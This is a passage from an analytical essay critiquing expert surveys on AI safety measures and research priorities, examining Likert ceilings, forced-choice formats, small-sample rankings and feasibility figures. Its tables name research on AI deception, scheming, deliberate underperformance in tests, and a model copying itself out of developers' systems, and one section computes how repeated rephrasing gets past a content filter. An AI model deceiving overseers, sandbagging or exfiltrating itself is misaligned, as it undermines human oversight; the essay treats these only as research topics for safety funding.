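Near-universal agreement is good evidence against the claim that specialists reject a practice in principle. A legislator who hears that only a fringe wants outside audits can reply that 50 of 51 panel members, about half of whom worked for developers, supported them. A standards body can start drafting without first arguing about whether the subject deserves a standard. The abstract wording also kept the survey short. Asking about three concrete versions of each practice would have taken 150 questions, and busy people might not have finished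 them.

The defence fails when people agree on a principle but want incompatible things. In the audit example, the auditor could be a firm that the developer hires or one that a regulator assigns. It could have the same access as any customer, or it could inspect the model's internal parameters, the training data and the company's records. If it finds a danger, it could tell the company in private, publish its findings or block the release. These options alone allow twelve kinds of audit, all of which fit the survey's statement.

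Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 50 supporters want a hired firm that reports in private, 16 want an accredited auditor that publishes its findings, and 14 want an auditor that can stop a release. Then 98% of the panel supports audits, but no version is the first choice of a majority. Those who want a stronger version might accept the weakest as better than nothing, and the consensus would then cover only that version. Some of them might instead oppose it because they think a weak audit gives false reassurance. A company could still adopt the private report and cite the 98% figure as support for it.

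Fathom found this pattern in its poll of the public. 90% of respondents rated child safety as "very important", but respondents split over whether companies should have to verify a product's safety before launch or could release it sooner and monitor it afterwards. Specialists also have details to work out. Participants at the workshop that accompanied the 2023 survey said more research was needed on how to allow outside scrutiny without revealing sensitive information. Developers and regulators need an answer to decide how much access an auditor can have.

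### Questions that make respondents choose

A forced-choice question makes respondents rank options or divide a fixed budget, so that supporting one option costs another. (Pollsters also use the term for something else. In the experiment that Pew Research Center (2019) describes, it means answering yes or no to every item instead of ticking all that apply. People could still say yes to all fifty practices, so that format would leave the ceiling in place.)

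In the following invented example, five specialists each divide 100 points among four practices that each had 98% support in the 2023 survey. The points represent shares of a safety team's working time.

| Practice | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Emma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run dangerous capability evaluations | 40 | 50 | 30 | 45 | 35 | 40 |
| Commission third-party audits | 35 | 20 | 45 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
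| Commission external red teams | 20 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 23 |
| Review research for harms before publishing it | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 7 |

All five respondents might strongly agree with all four practices, in which case audits and reviews of research would tie on a Likert scale. Here, audits get more than four times as many points as reviews of research.

The five may have given reviews few points because a review takes less time than an audit, not because they think little of reviews. The instructions therefore have to make clear whether points stand for effort or for value. Respondents may also answer tactically, since someone who expects the others to put plenty of points on evaluations could give all of hers to a favourite practice that they neglect. And a budget makes respondents choose between practices even when one depends on another, as an audit of a company's evaluations depends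 on the company having run them.

Other formats bring in costs in different ways, and each demands more of the respondent than a Likert scale.

| Format | What researchers learn | What it costs the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | A complete order without ties | Weighing every practice against the rest, which is hard with more than about 20 |
| Best-worst choices | An order for a long list | Many short, repetitive questions |
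| Points budget | How large the gaps are | Arithmetic, and a list short enough to keep in view |
| Scenarios with a stated cost | The price at which support gives way | Slow reading, and accepting assumptions they may doubt |
| Named actor and enforcement | Which version of a practice people support | Knowledge of laws and institutions |

*Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey* (Del Grande and Kaczorowski, 2023) reports a randomised trial in Quebec in which 36 patients and clinicians either rated or ranked 41 possible priorities for heart disease care. The rating group used a seven-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". Their ratings of the leading items clustered at the top of the scale, even though it measured importance rather than agreement. The rankings had no such ceiling.

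Both groups chose the same top six, in a slightly different order, but each group's seventh choice was missing from the other's shortlist. This suggests that a rating scale can identify the clear winners. In the 2023 survey, however, the top tier contained twenty practices, and most developers would want to know which of them to start with.

Ranking was harder than rating. On a scale where 7 meant "very easy", the median was 4 in the ranking group and 6 in the rating group. The last questionnaire took the rankers 21 minutes on average and the raters 12, though in so small a trial that difference could just about be chance. Five rankers dropped out, compared with one rater, which could be chance too. Only 47% of the rankers gave reasons, against 78% of the raters, a serious loss for a survey meant to find out why people favour a practice. Del Grande and Kaczorowski conclude that researchers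 may prefer ratings unless they particularly want to avoid ceiling effects, which anyone repeating the 2023 survey would have good reason to do.

Researchers can reduce the burden by asking for only part of a ranking. In *Expert consensus on passive heating interventions to promote skeletal muscle strength*, a survey about heat treatment for muscles, experts ranked the five most important statements for each question. Uuk and colleagues had their panel pick a top ten. An easier method is to write the limit into the rating scale. *Prioritizing supports and services to help older adults age in place* defined a score of 10 as "amongst the top 1 or 2 things" an older person needs. Respondents can still give a 10 to more than two items, but they at least know that this breaks the rule.

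Best-worst choices are probably the most practical format for a long list. The respondent sees five practices at a time and picks the most and the least important, which settles seven of the ten possible comparisons between them. Showing each of fifty practices three times would take 30 such questions, which is a lot to add to a survey's other questions. A survey could instead have everyone rate all fifty and then use best-worst choices for only the twenty rated highest, which would take 12 best-worst questions.

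Ranking practices or assigning them points shows which ones people prefer, but not how much delay or expense they would accept. To measure that, a scenario has to specify the delay or expense. One version might say that developers should commission an outside audit before release even if it delays the release by two weeks, and other versions could say three months or a year. Questions about staff time could specify 10% or 30% of researchers instead of a "significant fraction". O'Brien and colleagues likewise fixed the sum at $10 million in their survey about research funding. Some respondents will reject the premise, such as an engineer who is sure that no audit takes a year, so they need a way to say so. A scenario that states the delay or expense but omits the benefit is also loaded, in the opposite direction from the 2023 statements.

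In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 14,239 members of the public in seven countries, including China, India and the United States. Each package prioritized either safety or innovation, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Participants first read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. When they rated the packages from 1 to 7, even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of 4, so someone who saw only the ratings could have concluded that the public supports every approach. Their choices showed a clear priority, with a gap of 12 percentage points between safety and innovation, about four times the gap on either of the other two features.

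A specialist panel could compare packages that each combine a length of delay, a level of auditor access and a power to block releases. If fifty people each judged ten pairs, they would produce 500 choices, but as with the 2023 ratings, these would not all be independent.

A package like that should also say who acts. Schuett and colleagues speculate that registering large training runs scored lower because the statement didn't name the state body. Naming the body can also produce unexpected answers. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* found that Americans rated US dominance in AI as very important, but preferred multinational and public-private partnerships when choosing among six kinds of oversight, which included the US government, a private company and no oversight. For audits, the statement could read, "A national regulator should assign the auditor and be able to block a release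 for up to 90 days." More people would answer "I don't know" to that than to the 2023 version. The statement would also need to name a specific regulator, because Americans and Europeans would have different ones in mind.

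## Rating safety measures against particular risks

In August 2024 Uuk and colleagues asked their panel whether each of 27 measures, if developers of large general-purpose models carried it out, would "effectively reduce" each of four risks. They wanted the answers to inform the code of practice that the EU was preparing for such developers. The four risks come from the AI Act:

- disruptions of critical sectors, including through cyberattacks
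- negative effects on democratic processes, such as elections and public debate
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and other serious risks to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

Of the 76 respondents, 29 worked on AI safety, 14 on discrimination and bias, 13 on democratic processes, 12 on CBRN risks and eight on critical infrastructure.

### How 37 measures became 27

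The researchers gathered candidate measures from academic papers, company reports and policy documents, looking for those with a plausible link to systemic risk, a record in related fields, or some existing use at companies. In June 2024, 15 people at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, rated 37 of these measures and discussed them at a workshop. They rated risk thresholds set by a third party highest. No measure was rated extremely effective by a majority, and the workshop participants concluded that developers would need a portfolio of measures.

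The researchers then cut the list to 27 measures. The cuts included limits on deepfakes of real people and labels for AI-generated content, which had been among the five lowest-rated measures in the pilot. One attendee objected that serious attackers would evade a deepfake ban. But these two measures were also the ones aimed most directly at deception in elections, so their absence may partly explain the low scores for democratic processes in the main survey.

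They also merged several measures into one item called "risk-focused governance structures". It covers board risk committees, chief risk officers, internal audit teams, ethics boards and a rule that more than one person must authorise critical decisions. The last two had also finished in the pilot's bottom five. An attendee wrote of ethics reviews, "Recent events at OpenAI indicate how ineffective these can be". The merged item did well in the main survey, but its score doesn't show whether respondents valued ethics boards or rated the item highly because of other measures, such as internal audit teams.

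### Whether a measure works and whether to adopt it

In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 78% of the panel agreed that developers should register large training runs with a state body. In 2024, only 46% of a different panel thought registration would effectively reduce CBRN risks, and 32% thought so for risks to democracy. The comparison is rough because the panels differed, but the answers are compatible. Registration informs a government about upcoming training runs without itself stopping them, so someone could support it while doubting that it would make an attack less likely.

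One of the 27 measures restricts what a released model can do, such as by removing its ability to browse the web or pursue long tasks alone. A respondent can think this would reduce the risk of cyberattacks and still oppose it because customers would lose too much functionality. Uuk and colleagues warn against treating agreement that a measure is effective as an endorsement of it, since they did not ask respondents to weigh drawbacks.

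The ratings also don't measure how large an effect respondents expected. Someone certain that audits would cut a risk by a tenth could give the same answer as someone who expected them to halve it. For example, 87% of respondents (66 of 76) agreed that audits would effectively reduce CBRN risks, which means they expected a worthwhile effect but not that they agreed on its size.

### Which scores depended on the risk

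The first eight rows below show the priority measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend. The other rows show measures whose scores varied widely or whose position changed in a later question. The percentages combine "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree", and the last column shows the share of respondents who included the measure in their preferred ten.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democracy | CBRN | Bias | In top ten |
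|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% | 55% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 82% | 70% | 86% | 78% | 53% |
| Third-party pre-deployment audits | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% | 64% |
| External assessment of a company's testing | 79% | 63% | 83% | 74% | 45% |
| Whistleblower protections | 72% | 66% | 75% | 70% | 54% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 74% | 59% | 79% | 63% | 49% |
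| Input and output filtering | 68% | 51% | 84% | 66% | 42% |
| Risk thresholds set by a third party | 72% | 51% | 78% | 54% | 45% |
| Restricting a model's capabilities | 72% | 49% | 75% | 33% | 41% |
| Advanced information security | 63% | 49% | 66% | 36% | 41% |
| Safety drills | 64% | 43% | 63% | 34% | 16% |
| Data curation | 51% | 41% | 71% | 66% | 33% |
| Unlearning techniques | 37% | 16% | 50% | 26% | 9% |
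| Advanced model access for outside researchers | 75% | 66% | 82% | 80% | 39% |
| Prohibiting high-stakes applications | 61% | 46% | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Ratings of capability restrictions varied most across risks, with a gap of 42 percentage points between CBRN risks and bias. That makes sense, because a model can discriminate against job applicants even if it can't browse the web or act on its own.

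Respondents also rated safety drills far higher against sudden dangers than against gradual ones. They commented that staff can rehearse an emergency, whereas bias and damage to democracy build up slowly and are hard to simulate. They said that methods for unlearning, which means removing a specific harmful ability from a trained model, were immature and that the ability might be recoverable. They also pointed out that knowledge inside a model is interlinked. An engineer might isolate what a model knows about designing pathogens, but there is no comparable body of knowledge to delete in order to protect an election.

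Data curation, the careful filtering of training data, drew more "strongly agree" answers on bias than any other measure (47%), but eight measures had higher combined totals of "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree". Some respondents thought filtering would take a lot of labour and could weaken the model overall.

Respondents were more guarded about the leading measures in their comments than in their scores. They compared incident reporting to airlines' systems and wanted it to cover near misses, though one expected regulators to receive more reports than they could handle. They liked audits because outsiders have less reason to be lenient, but noted that auditors lack standard methods and may miss biases or slowly developing harms. Several said that the quality of a risk assessment depends on how independent the assessor is. The researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to summarise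 about 120 pages of such comments, then reviewed its work themselves.

A low score can reflect respondents' uncertainty rather than a belief that the measure would fail, because the percentages include people who answered "I don't know" in the total. For advanced information security, between 21% and 25% gave that answer, depending on the risk. Of the 60 who gave another answer on CBRN risks, 50 (83%) agreed that better security would help. For unlearning, between a quarter and 30% answered "I don't know". A legislator who ranks measures by these scores will undervalue technical measures that some respondents felt unable to judge.

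### Choosing a set of ten

Respondents also had to pick the combination of ten measures they thought would most reduce systemic risks. This limited the ceiling effect.

The top of the ranking barely changed between the average ratings across the four risks and the sets of ten. Audits moved ahead of incident reporting, and pre-deployment risk assessments and whistleblower protections stayed near the top. Other measures moved much further. Prohibiting high-stakes applications rose from 24th of 27 to sixth, while advanced access for outside researchers, such as permission to inspect a model's internal workings, fell from fourth to 14th.

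Uuk and colleagues suggest that a prohibition may work better alongside other measures, though they add that some of the shifts may be inconsistent answers to a long survey. The shifts could also come from the survey's wording. The list described prohibition as requiring know-your-customer checks, so respondents who chose it got both measures while using only one of their ten choices. Researcher access overlaps with audits, so respondents may not have wanted to use two choices on them. The question also asked about systemic risks in general. A respondent who cared mostly about biological weapons could fill the set with measures against them, while the average ratings count all four risks equally.

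Each person picked ten of 27 measures, so the average measure had to appear in 37% of the sets. If all 76 people had picked at random, most measures would have appeared in between about 26% and 48% of sets. Audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protections, pre-deployment risk assessments and, narrowly, risk-focused governance were picked more often than that. Fine-tuning restrictions, registration of training runs, harmlessness training (the standard method of training a model to avoid unsafe behaviour), safety drills and unlearning were picked less often. The other 17 fell within the range expected from chance, so their order means little.

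The paper describes its eight priority measures as those that more than 40% of respondents put in their top ten and more than 50% rated as effective against every risk. Two other measures also meet both criteria, releasing powerful models in stages and devoting a significant fraction of staff and computing power to safety. The abstract singles out three measures that more than 60% of respondents agreed were effective against every risk and more than 40% put in their top ten. By the published figures, six measures qualify. One of them is whistleblower protections, which received one more top-ten pick than pre-deployment risk assessments. The three in the abstract do have the highest average ratings, which is a better reason to single them out.

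The choice of panel also affected the sets of ten. Only two of the 29 AI safety specialists included risk assessments before a model's development, compared with 24 of the 47 people from other fields. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, even among 27 comparisons. These assessments require forecasting what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and several respondents doubted that forecasters could do this. A panel with more AI safety specialists would probably have ranked the measure near the bottom. Staged release showed the opposite pattern, with 17 of the 29 specialists including it compared with 14 of the 47 others, although one gap of that size among 27 comparisons could be due to chance.

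### Ideal conditions and a mostly outside panel

Respondents were told to assume that every measure was "legally required, well-executed, and overseen by a competent regulator" so that they would judge each measure at its best. Without this instruction, one person might rate audits lower because auditors can't find a certain flaw, and another because they expect Congress or the European Parliament to weaken the law.

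Assuming that each measure is well executed also removes the main objections that respondents raised. A well-executed audit has, by definition, an independent auditor with adequate methods, which may be why 79% expected audits to reduce bias even though some commenters doubted that auditors would spot it. Several participants complained that effectiveness depended on these "ifs", and the researchers accept that the survey may have overestimated some practical effects. The overestimate is unlikely to be equal across measures, so subtracting the same number of points from every score would not correct it. For example, a regulator can see whether a company filed a risk assessment, but will find it much harder to see whether a whistleblower's career stalled.

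The paper's ratings do not establish its claim that measures relying on developers' internal processes "were considered less effective unless they included independent oversight". Respondents never rated the measures both with and without such oversight, and they scored investment in safety, an internal measure, higher than third-party thresholds on three of the four risks. The claim must rest on the written comments, where distrust of self-regulation was common.

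The description of third-party thresholds allowed a regulator to set them alone. But when *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements on thresholds between August and October 2024, they generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds on their own. They were divided over how to set the different types and over what role limits based on computing power should play. So a legislator can't cite the 51–78% who thought third-party thresholds would work as support for any particular way of setting them.

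Six panel members (7.9%) came from industry, too few to compare with the rest. The researchers had invited about 52 people from industry, so the response rate for that group was near 12%, half the rate for the panel as a whole. Another 29 people began the survey but didn't finish, and the researchers excluded their answers.

Uuk and colleagues say that their design let experts assess measures within their own fields, but the charts pool everyone's ratings on each risk, which makes the panel's breadth less useful than it seems. Only 12 of the 76 people who rated measures against CBRN risks specialised in those risks, and the scores on critical sectors come from a group with just eight specialists in critical infrastructure. Separate results for the specialists in each field would be imprecise with such small groups, but they would show whether the specialists agreed with everyone else.

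### What "feasible" meant

The paper reports that at least 91% of experts considered each measure technically feasible, but the researchers did not ask them to rate feasibility. "Not feasible" was one of seven possible answers to the question about effectiveness, along with five levels of agreement and "I don't know". The researchers asked experts to choose "Not feasible" if the science was too immature for a developer to carry out the measure robustly.

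The 91% includes everyone who did not choose "not feasible", even those who answered "I don't know" or strongly disagreed that the measure would work. In a group of ten people considering unlearning, five might agree that it would help, one might disagree, three might not know and one might pick "not feasible". By this method, 90% consider it feasible, though three of those nine expressed no view.

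The figures also seem to be averages over the four risks. One of the lowest nonzero values is 1.7%, which cannot be a share of 76 people, since one person is 1.3% and two are 2.6%. If so, someone who thought unlearning was feasible against pathogen design but not against bias would add only a fraction of one person to the share who objected.

The measures with the highest shares of "not feasible" answers were know-your-customer checks (9%), unlearning (8%) and sharing safety cases (7%), which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Only 24 people commented on feasibility, and their comments expressed more doubt than these percentages reflect. They broadly agreed that methods for assessing risks before development were not yet mature, but only 6% of answers on that measure were "not feasible". The option also covered only scientific and technical obstacles, so a measure could count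 as feasible even if it was impossible to fund, staff or reconcile with competition law. A better questionnaire would ask everyone about effectiveness and, in a separate question, whether a developer could carry out the measure within a stated time.

### Perceived and measured effectiveness

Engineers can test some of these measures directly. To test a filter, they send a model a set of dangerous requests and count how many get through. To test unlearning, they retrain the model on related material and see whether the lost ability returns, a concern respondents raised. To test auditors, they plant a flaw in a model and count how many teams find it.

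Such results still do not show how much a measure reduces risk. Suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests. If each new phrasing has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 phrasings has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The filter might deter a casual user but barely slow a determined one, so its value depends on who is attacking and what other safeguards are in place. Some respondents asked for this kind of detail, telling the researchers that they could have judged measures more precisely against specific scenarios, such as a state using AI to develop a new pathogen.

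Incident counts can make an effective organisational measure look harmful. A good reporting system, for example, will probably raise the number of recorded incidents in its first year because companies start to disclose what they used to keep quiet. An evaluator would need a count that doesn't depend on the reports, such as outages that customers notice, and enough companies or years to compare. There will hopefully never be enough AI-assisted biological attacks to evaluate measures against them this way.

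Later survey work has asked experts to estimate the likelihood of catastrophe with mitigation, but has not measured mitigation's effects. Saeri and colleagues asked their 2026 panel how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. The experts gave 18 of the risks a probability above 10% under business as usual, but only five under "pragmatic mitigations": dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

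The drop from 18 risks to five may overstate the effect, because a risk leaves the list whether it falls from 11% to 9% or from 40% to 1%. That panel still put weapons and cyberattacks above 10%, while measures against CBRN risks had received some of the highest scores in the 2024 survey. The two results are compatible, since a measure can reduce a risk effectively and still leave a large one. The panels and definitions also differed, and pragmatic mitigations may be much less effective than the perfectly run ones that the 2024 respondents imagined.

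## Ranking technical research by importance and tractability

Respondents to the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues gave unlearning low marks partly because the methods were immature. More funding might improve them. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists whether solving each of 105 areas of technical research would make AI much safer, and whether $10 million would bring progress. For the area that includes unlearning, the average answer to both questions was exactly neutral. That area ranked 67th of the 76 that received enough ratings to rank.

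### How 105 areas became 76

The researchers took their first list of research areas largely from Anwar and colleagues' 2024 review of open problems in the safety of large language models. They sorted the areas into 20 categories, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and hardware security. About 15 experts suggested changes in one-to-one discussions in October and November 2024, and the researchers clarified the descriptions and rating scales in response to a small pilot in December. They left out research on governance and social factors, so funders can't use the results to decide whether technical work deserves more money than policy work. Respondents later named 16 technical directions that were missing from the list.

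The researchers invited 470 people on 21 December 2024 and another 45, from categories with few answers, in late February. By 4 March 2025, 53 of the 515 had taken part, a response rate of 10.3%, although the paper gives 10.6%. Of the 43 who described their background, about half were academics and 84% worked in machine learning or computer science.

Respondents chose one or more categories that matched their expertise. They gave each area in those categories two ratings from 1 to 5, one for its importance in reducing severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage) and one for its tractability with another $10 million over two years.

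The respondents made 546 assessments, or about ten each. The average for each of the 105 areas was 5.2, though the paper seems to give this figure as the average per respondent.

The researchers dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, so an area's absence from the ranking isn't evidence about its merits. The dropped areas include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Auditing mechanisms are among the 29, so a funder can't use the ranking to judge whether research on audits is a good investment, even though audits were the most popular choice in the 2024 survey's sets of ten. Another dropped area is the evaluation of models' ability to do AI research. The definition of severe harm may have put some people off, since researchers who study privacy or discrimination seldom measure harm in deaths.

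### What came first and last

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability to get what they call its promise, with a maximum of 25. These were the top five:

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluating CBRN capabilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
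| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Evaluating cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as the fact that someone is testing it.

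The researchers count six of the top ten areas as evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The bottom three concern the theory of why deep learning works. The researchers conclude that specialists prefer practical evaluation to theory, and that this supports the 2023 survey, in which almost everyone endorsed dangerous capability evaluations. The two results are consistent, but someone can agree that developers should run evaluations without expecting research on them to advance quickly.

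Very few people produced these patterns. Because respondents chose whole categories, the same few people probably rated most of the areas in each category. The evaluations of CBRN, deception and cyber capabilities all belong to a category with three or four raters, so one small group may account for three of the top five places. Another group of three people produced the bottom three places. All six areas on interactions between AI agents ranked in the top 18, which the researchers take as a sign of growing concern, but at most seven people rated each one.

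In written comments, some respondents expressed reservations that the scores don't reflect. One worried that research on forecasting new abilities could also help developers build more capable models, which might cancel out its benefit for safety. Others noted that tools for monitoring agents resemble tools for surveillance, and wanted funders to favour monitoring outside direct government control.

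### One answer can change the winner

The top area's score is 21.25, its importance (5.00) multiplied by its average tractability (4.25). If one of the four people who rated its tractability had given one point less, that average would have been 4.00 and the score 20.00, which would have put the area third.

The ranking is just as sensitive to a missing answer. Four people rated this area's tractability but only three rated its importance, so at least one skipped the importance question or answered "I don't know". If that person had chosen "agree", the area's average importance would have been 4.75 and it would have tied for second place, while "neutral" would have put it in a tie for fourth. CBRN evaluations, which ranked second, would have dropped to fifth if one of its three raters had scored its importance one point lower.

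Statistical intervals are equally wide. Four ratings that average 4.25 vary least when they are one 5 and three 4s. Even then, if the four were a random sample of specialists, a rough 95% interval for average tractability would start at about 3.45. Multiplied by an importance of 5, that gives a promise of about 17, close to the score of the area in 15th place. This calculation also leaves out any uncertainty in the importance rating, which comes from three people.

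Research on detecting abilities that a model has but doesn't show, for example because it deliberately underperforms in tests, ranked sixth with a score of 18.59. This is the best-supported result near the top. Sixteen people rated the area, and if one of them had scored its tractability one point lower, it would have dropped only one place. A rough 95% interval for its score is 17 to 20. A funder could reasonably prefer it to any of the five areas above it.

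O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they fell short of their target for responses, and they ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. But their minimum of three raters per area was low, and 29 of the 76 ranked areas had only three or four ratings for importance. Grouping the areas into a few broad tiers would have been more accurate than publishing scores to two decimal places.

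### Where respondents agreed

The researchers measured disagreement by averaging the variances for importance and tractability. Respondents agreed most on detecting hidden abilities (0.29), followed by security among interacting agents (0.34), checking that interpretability methods work (0.44), methods and metrics for evaluation (0.45) and monitoring agents (0.47).

Disagreement was greatest over building AI systems whose safety engineers can prove mathematically (2.80). Its average importance of 3.92 looks like mild support. But only two sets of twelve answers fit both that average and the published variance:

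- eight "strongly agree", three "disagree" and one "strongly disagree"
- seven "strongly agree", two "agree", one "disagree" and two "strongly disagree"

Most of the twelve were enthusiastic, but at least a quarter disagreed that the work would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. A funder willing to back a contested idea might prefer this area to one that everybody mildly likes.

Interpretability researchers also disagreed sharply about the value of tracing which parts of a model do what (2.56), but they agreed that someone should test whether such methods can be trusted. Data centre security drew the third-most disagreement (2.21), followed by limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks (2.00) and making hardware tamper-proof (1.95).

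### What the multiplication assumes

Suppose that solving a problem would remove 40% of the risk of severe harm, and that $10 million would bring researchers a tenth of the way to a solution. If partial progress brings a proportional benefit, spending the $10 million would reduce the risk by 4%. O'Brien and colleagues likewise multiply an area's importance score by its tractability score, because they think an area must do well on both to deserve priority. Adding the scores would have made it easier for high importance to make up for low tractability.

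Respondents, however, rated their agreement instead of estimating quantities like 40% or a tenth. Those who chose "strongly agree" were confident the benefit would be significant, but their answers don't show how large it would be. An area that could prevent a pandemic and one that could prevent a single deadly accident might both score 5.

Likert answers are also ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them. Multiplying them treats the step from "neutral" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". It also requires a true zero, which a scale from 1 to 5 doesn't have. If everyone strongly agreed that an area was important and strongly disagreed that money would help, the area would still score 5 × 1 = 5.

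The numbers assigned to the answers affect the ranking slightly. Renumbering the same answers from 0 to 4 leaves the top five in the same order, but access control, which covers who and what can reach a model's internal parameters, falls from 44th to 48th because its low tractability now lowers its score more.

Multiplying averages can also produce a promise score that differs from every respondent's own. If one person rates an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another does the reverse, each person's ratings multiply to 5, but both averages are 3, so the promise score is 9.

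A funder can avoid most of these problems by ignoring the promise score and reading the two averages separately. A small foundation might first rule out areas with low tractability and then look for the most important of the rest.

### Experts judging their own fields

Having experts rate only the areas they know avoids uninformed guesses, but people tend to choose fields they think matter, and they may gain from a high score. Respondents read in the questionnaire's introduction that the results would guide funders, so many were in effect judging whether their own line of work should get another $10 million.

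If experts in every field added half a point to their ratings, the ranking would barely change, but too many areas would pass a fixed threshold such as 4. If only experts in some fields did so, the ranking would be wrong too. Because different people rated each category, readers cannot tell from the data whether a high score reflects a promising area or generous raters.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that asking everyone to stay within their expertise should make the bias more uniform across areas, but add that they could not check whether people favoured their own research because answers were anonymous. The three raters of deep learning theory evidently didn't inflate their scores, since they put the importance of its areas between 2.00 and 2.67, but this doesn't show that specialists in other fields were equally restrained. O'Brien and colleagues propose asking future respondents to state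 their own research areas and including this in the analysis. A survey could also have people from neighbouring fields rate the same areas, to show how far insiders' scores exceed outsiders'.

Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both measures, which the paper calls a strong signal for funders. But respondents rated about ten areas each, mostly in fields they had chosen. If each area had only a 30% chance of meeting that threshold, independently of the others, someone who rated ten would still have a 97% chance of rating at least one that high (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

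### Important work that two years won't finish

The paper's summary describes eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. The table in the body lists nine:

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Secure supply chains for hardware and software | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) |
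| How language models reason, and the limits of that reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out of the developer's systems | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Protecting a model's parameters and encryption keys | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) |
| Confidential computing, which protects data while a computer processes it | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) |
| Detecting altered models or poisoned training data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) |
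| Finding out what a model knows but doesn't report | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |
| Using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones step by step | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) |

According to the summary, all eight concern either security engineering or a deeper understanding of models. The last row fits neither description, so it is probably the one left out.

"Not tractable" is too strong for most of these areas. Only two scored below the neutral point of 3, and four people rated each of those. Research on how models reason is on the paper's list of the fifteen most promising areas. According to the paper, every area on that list scored at least 4 on both measures, but this one scored 3.50 on tractability and another, on the safety of interacting agents, scored 3.86. Applying the rule strictly still gives fifteen areas, with these two replaced by research on transparency and communication between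 agents and research on aligning AI with several value systems at once.

The two-year limit and the requirement that advances be measurable both count against slow research. The measurability requirement also favours evaluation research, because a new test is easier to demonstrate than a better understanding of how a model reasons.

A low score doesn't show whether money or time is the obstacle. Someone would disagree with the statement whether they thought secure supply chains needed $200 million or ten years of work. The paper advises funders to spend more than $10 million on such areas over two to five years, but the survey didn't include a question about whether that would be enough. A second question about, say, $100 million over five years would have tested the advice.

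O'Brien and colleagues accept that their definitions put long-term work at a disadvantage. They defend the definitions as a practical guide for people who must allocate money soon, and they published the separate table for funders with more money or patience. That is a fair reason to ask about $10 million, but those funders can learn from the table only where $10 million would not be enough.

### Use by funders and later rankings

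In their summary for the institute's website, O'Brien and colleagues urge Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation to fund the most promising areas. They name no funder that has used the ranking. Later grants to the top areas wouldn't prove that funders had used it, because funders were already interested in those areas. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had planned to spend $40 million on 21 areas, including testing whether models can hide dangerous behaviour, through a call for proposals that closed in April 2025, a month before the survey came out.

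The paper calls dangerous capability evaluations underfunded relative to their importance, but respondents didn't rate how much money any area already received. The evidence comes from comments, in which five of the 31 people who gave priority to work on anticipating dangerous capabilities wrote that the main bottleneck was a lack of money for top talent.

The researchers hoped to keep the survey continuously updated, but no second round seems to have appeared by October 2026. The website of ICML, a machine learning conference, lists a 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues called "AI Safety & Security Research Priorities". This is the same survey of the same 53 people under a slightly different title, so it isn't a replication.

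Later exercises have set priorities differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) relied on rounds of feedback from contributors instead of scores. The closest successor to the 2025 survey, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers only AI security. Fourteen workshop participants scored possible projects, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be. The paper's measure of cost-effectiveness combines importance, effort and how far others are already addressing the problem, the last of which the 2025 survey left out. Effort includes both expense and the difficulty of coordinating organisations.

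Only two projects ranked in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness: sharing information about incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance but was not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness. In 2025 it had similarly scored higher for importance than for tractability. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the most important projects are also among the hardest.

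Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems and helped design the method. Standards for security testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit if others adopt such recommendations. They had independent reviewers check whether the method favoured their interests. Readers of the 2025 survey have no comparable information about its anonymous raters.

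## Asking alignment researchers which research is promising or neglected

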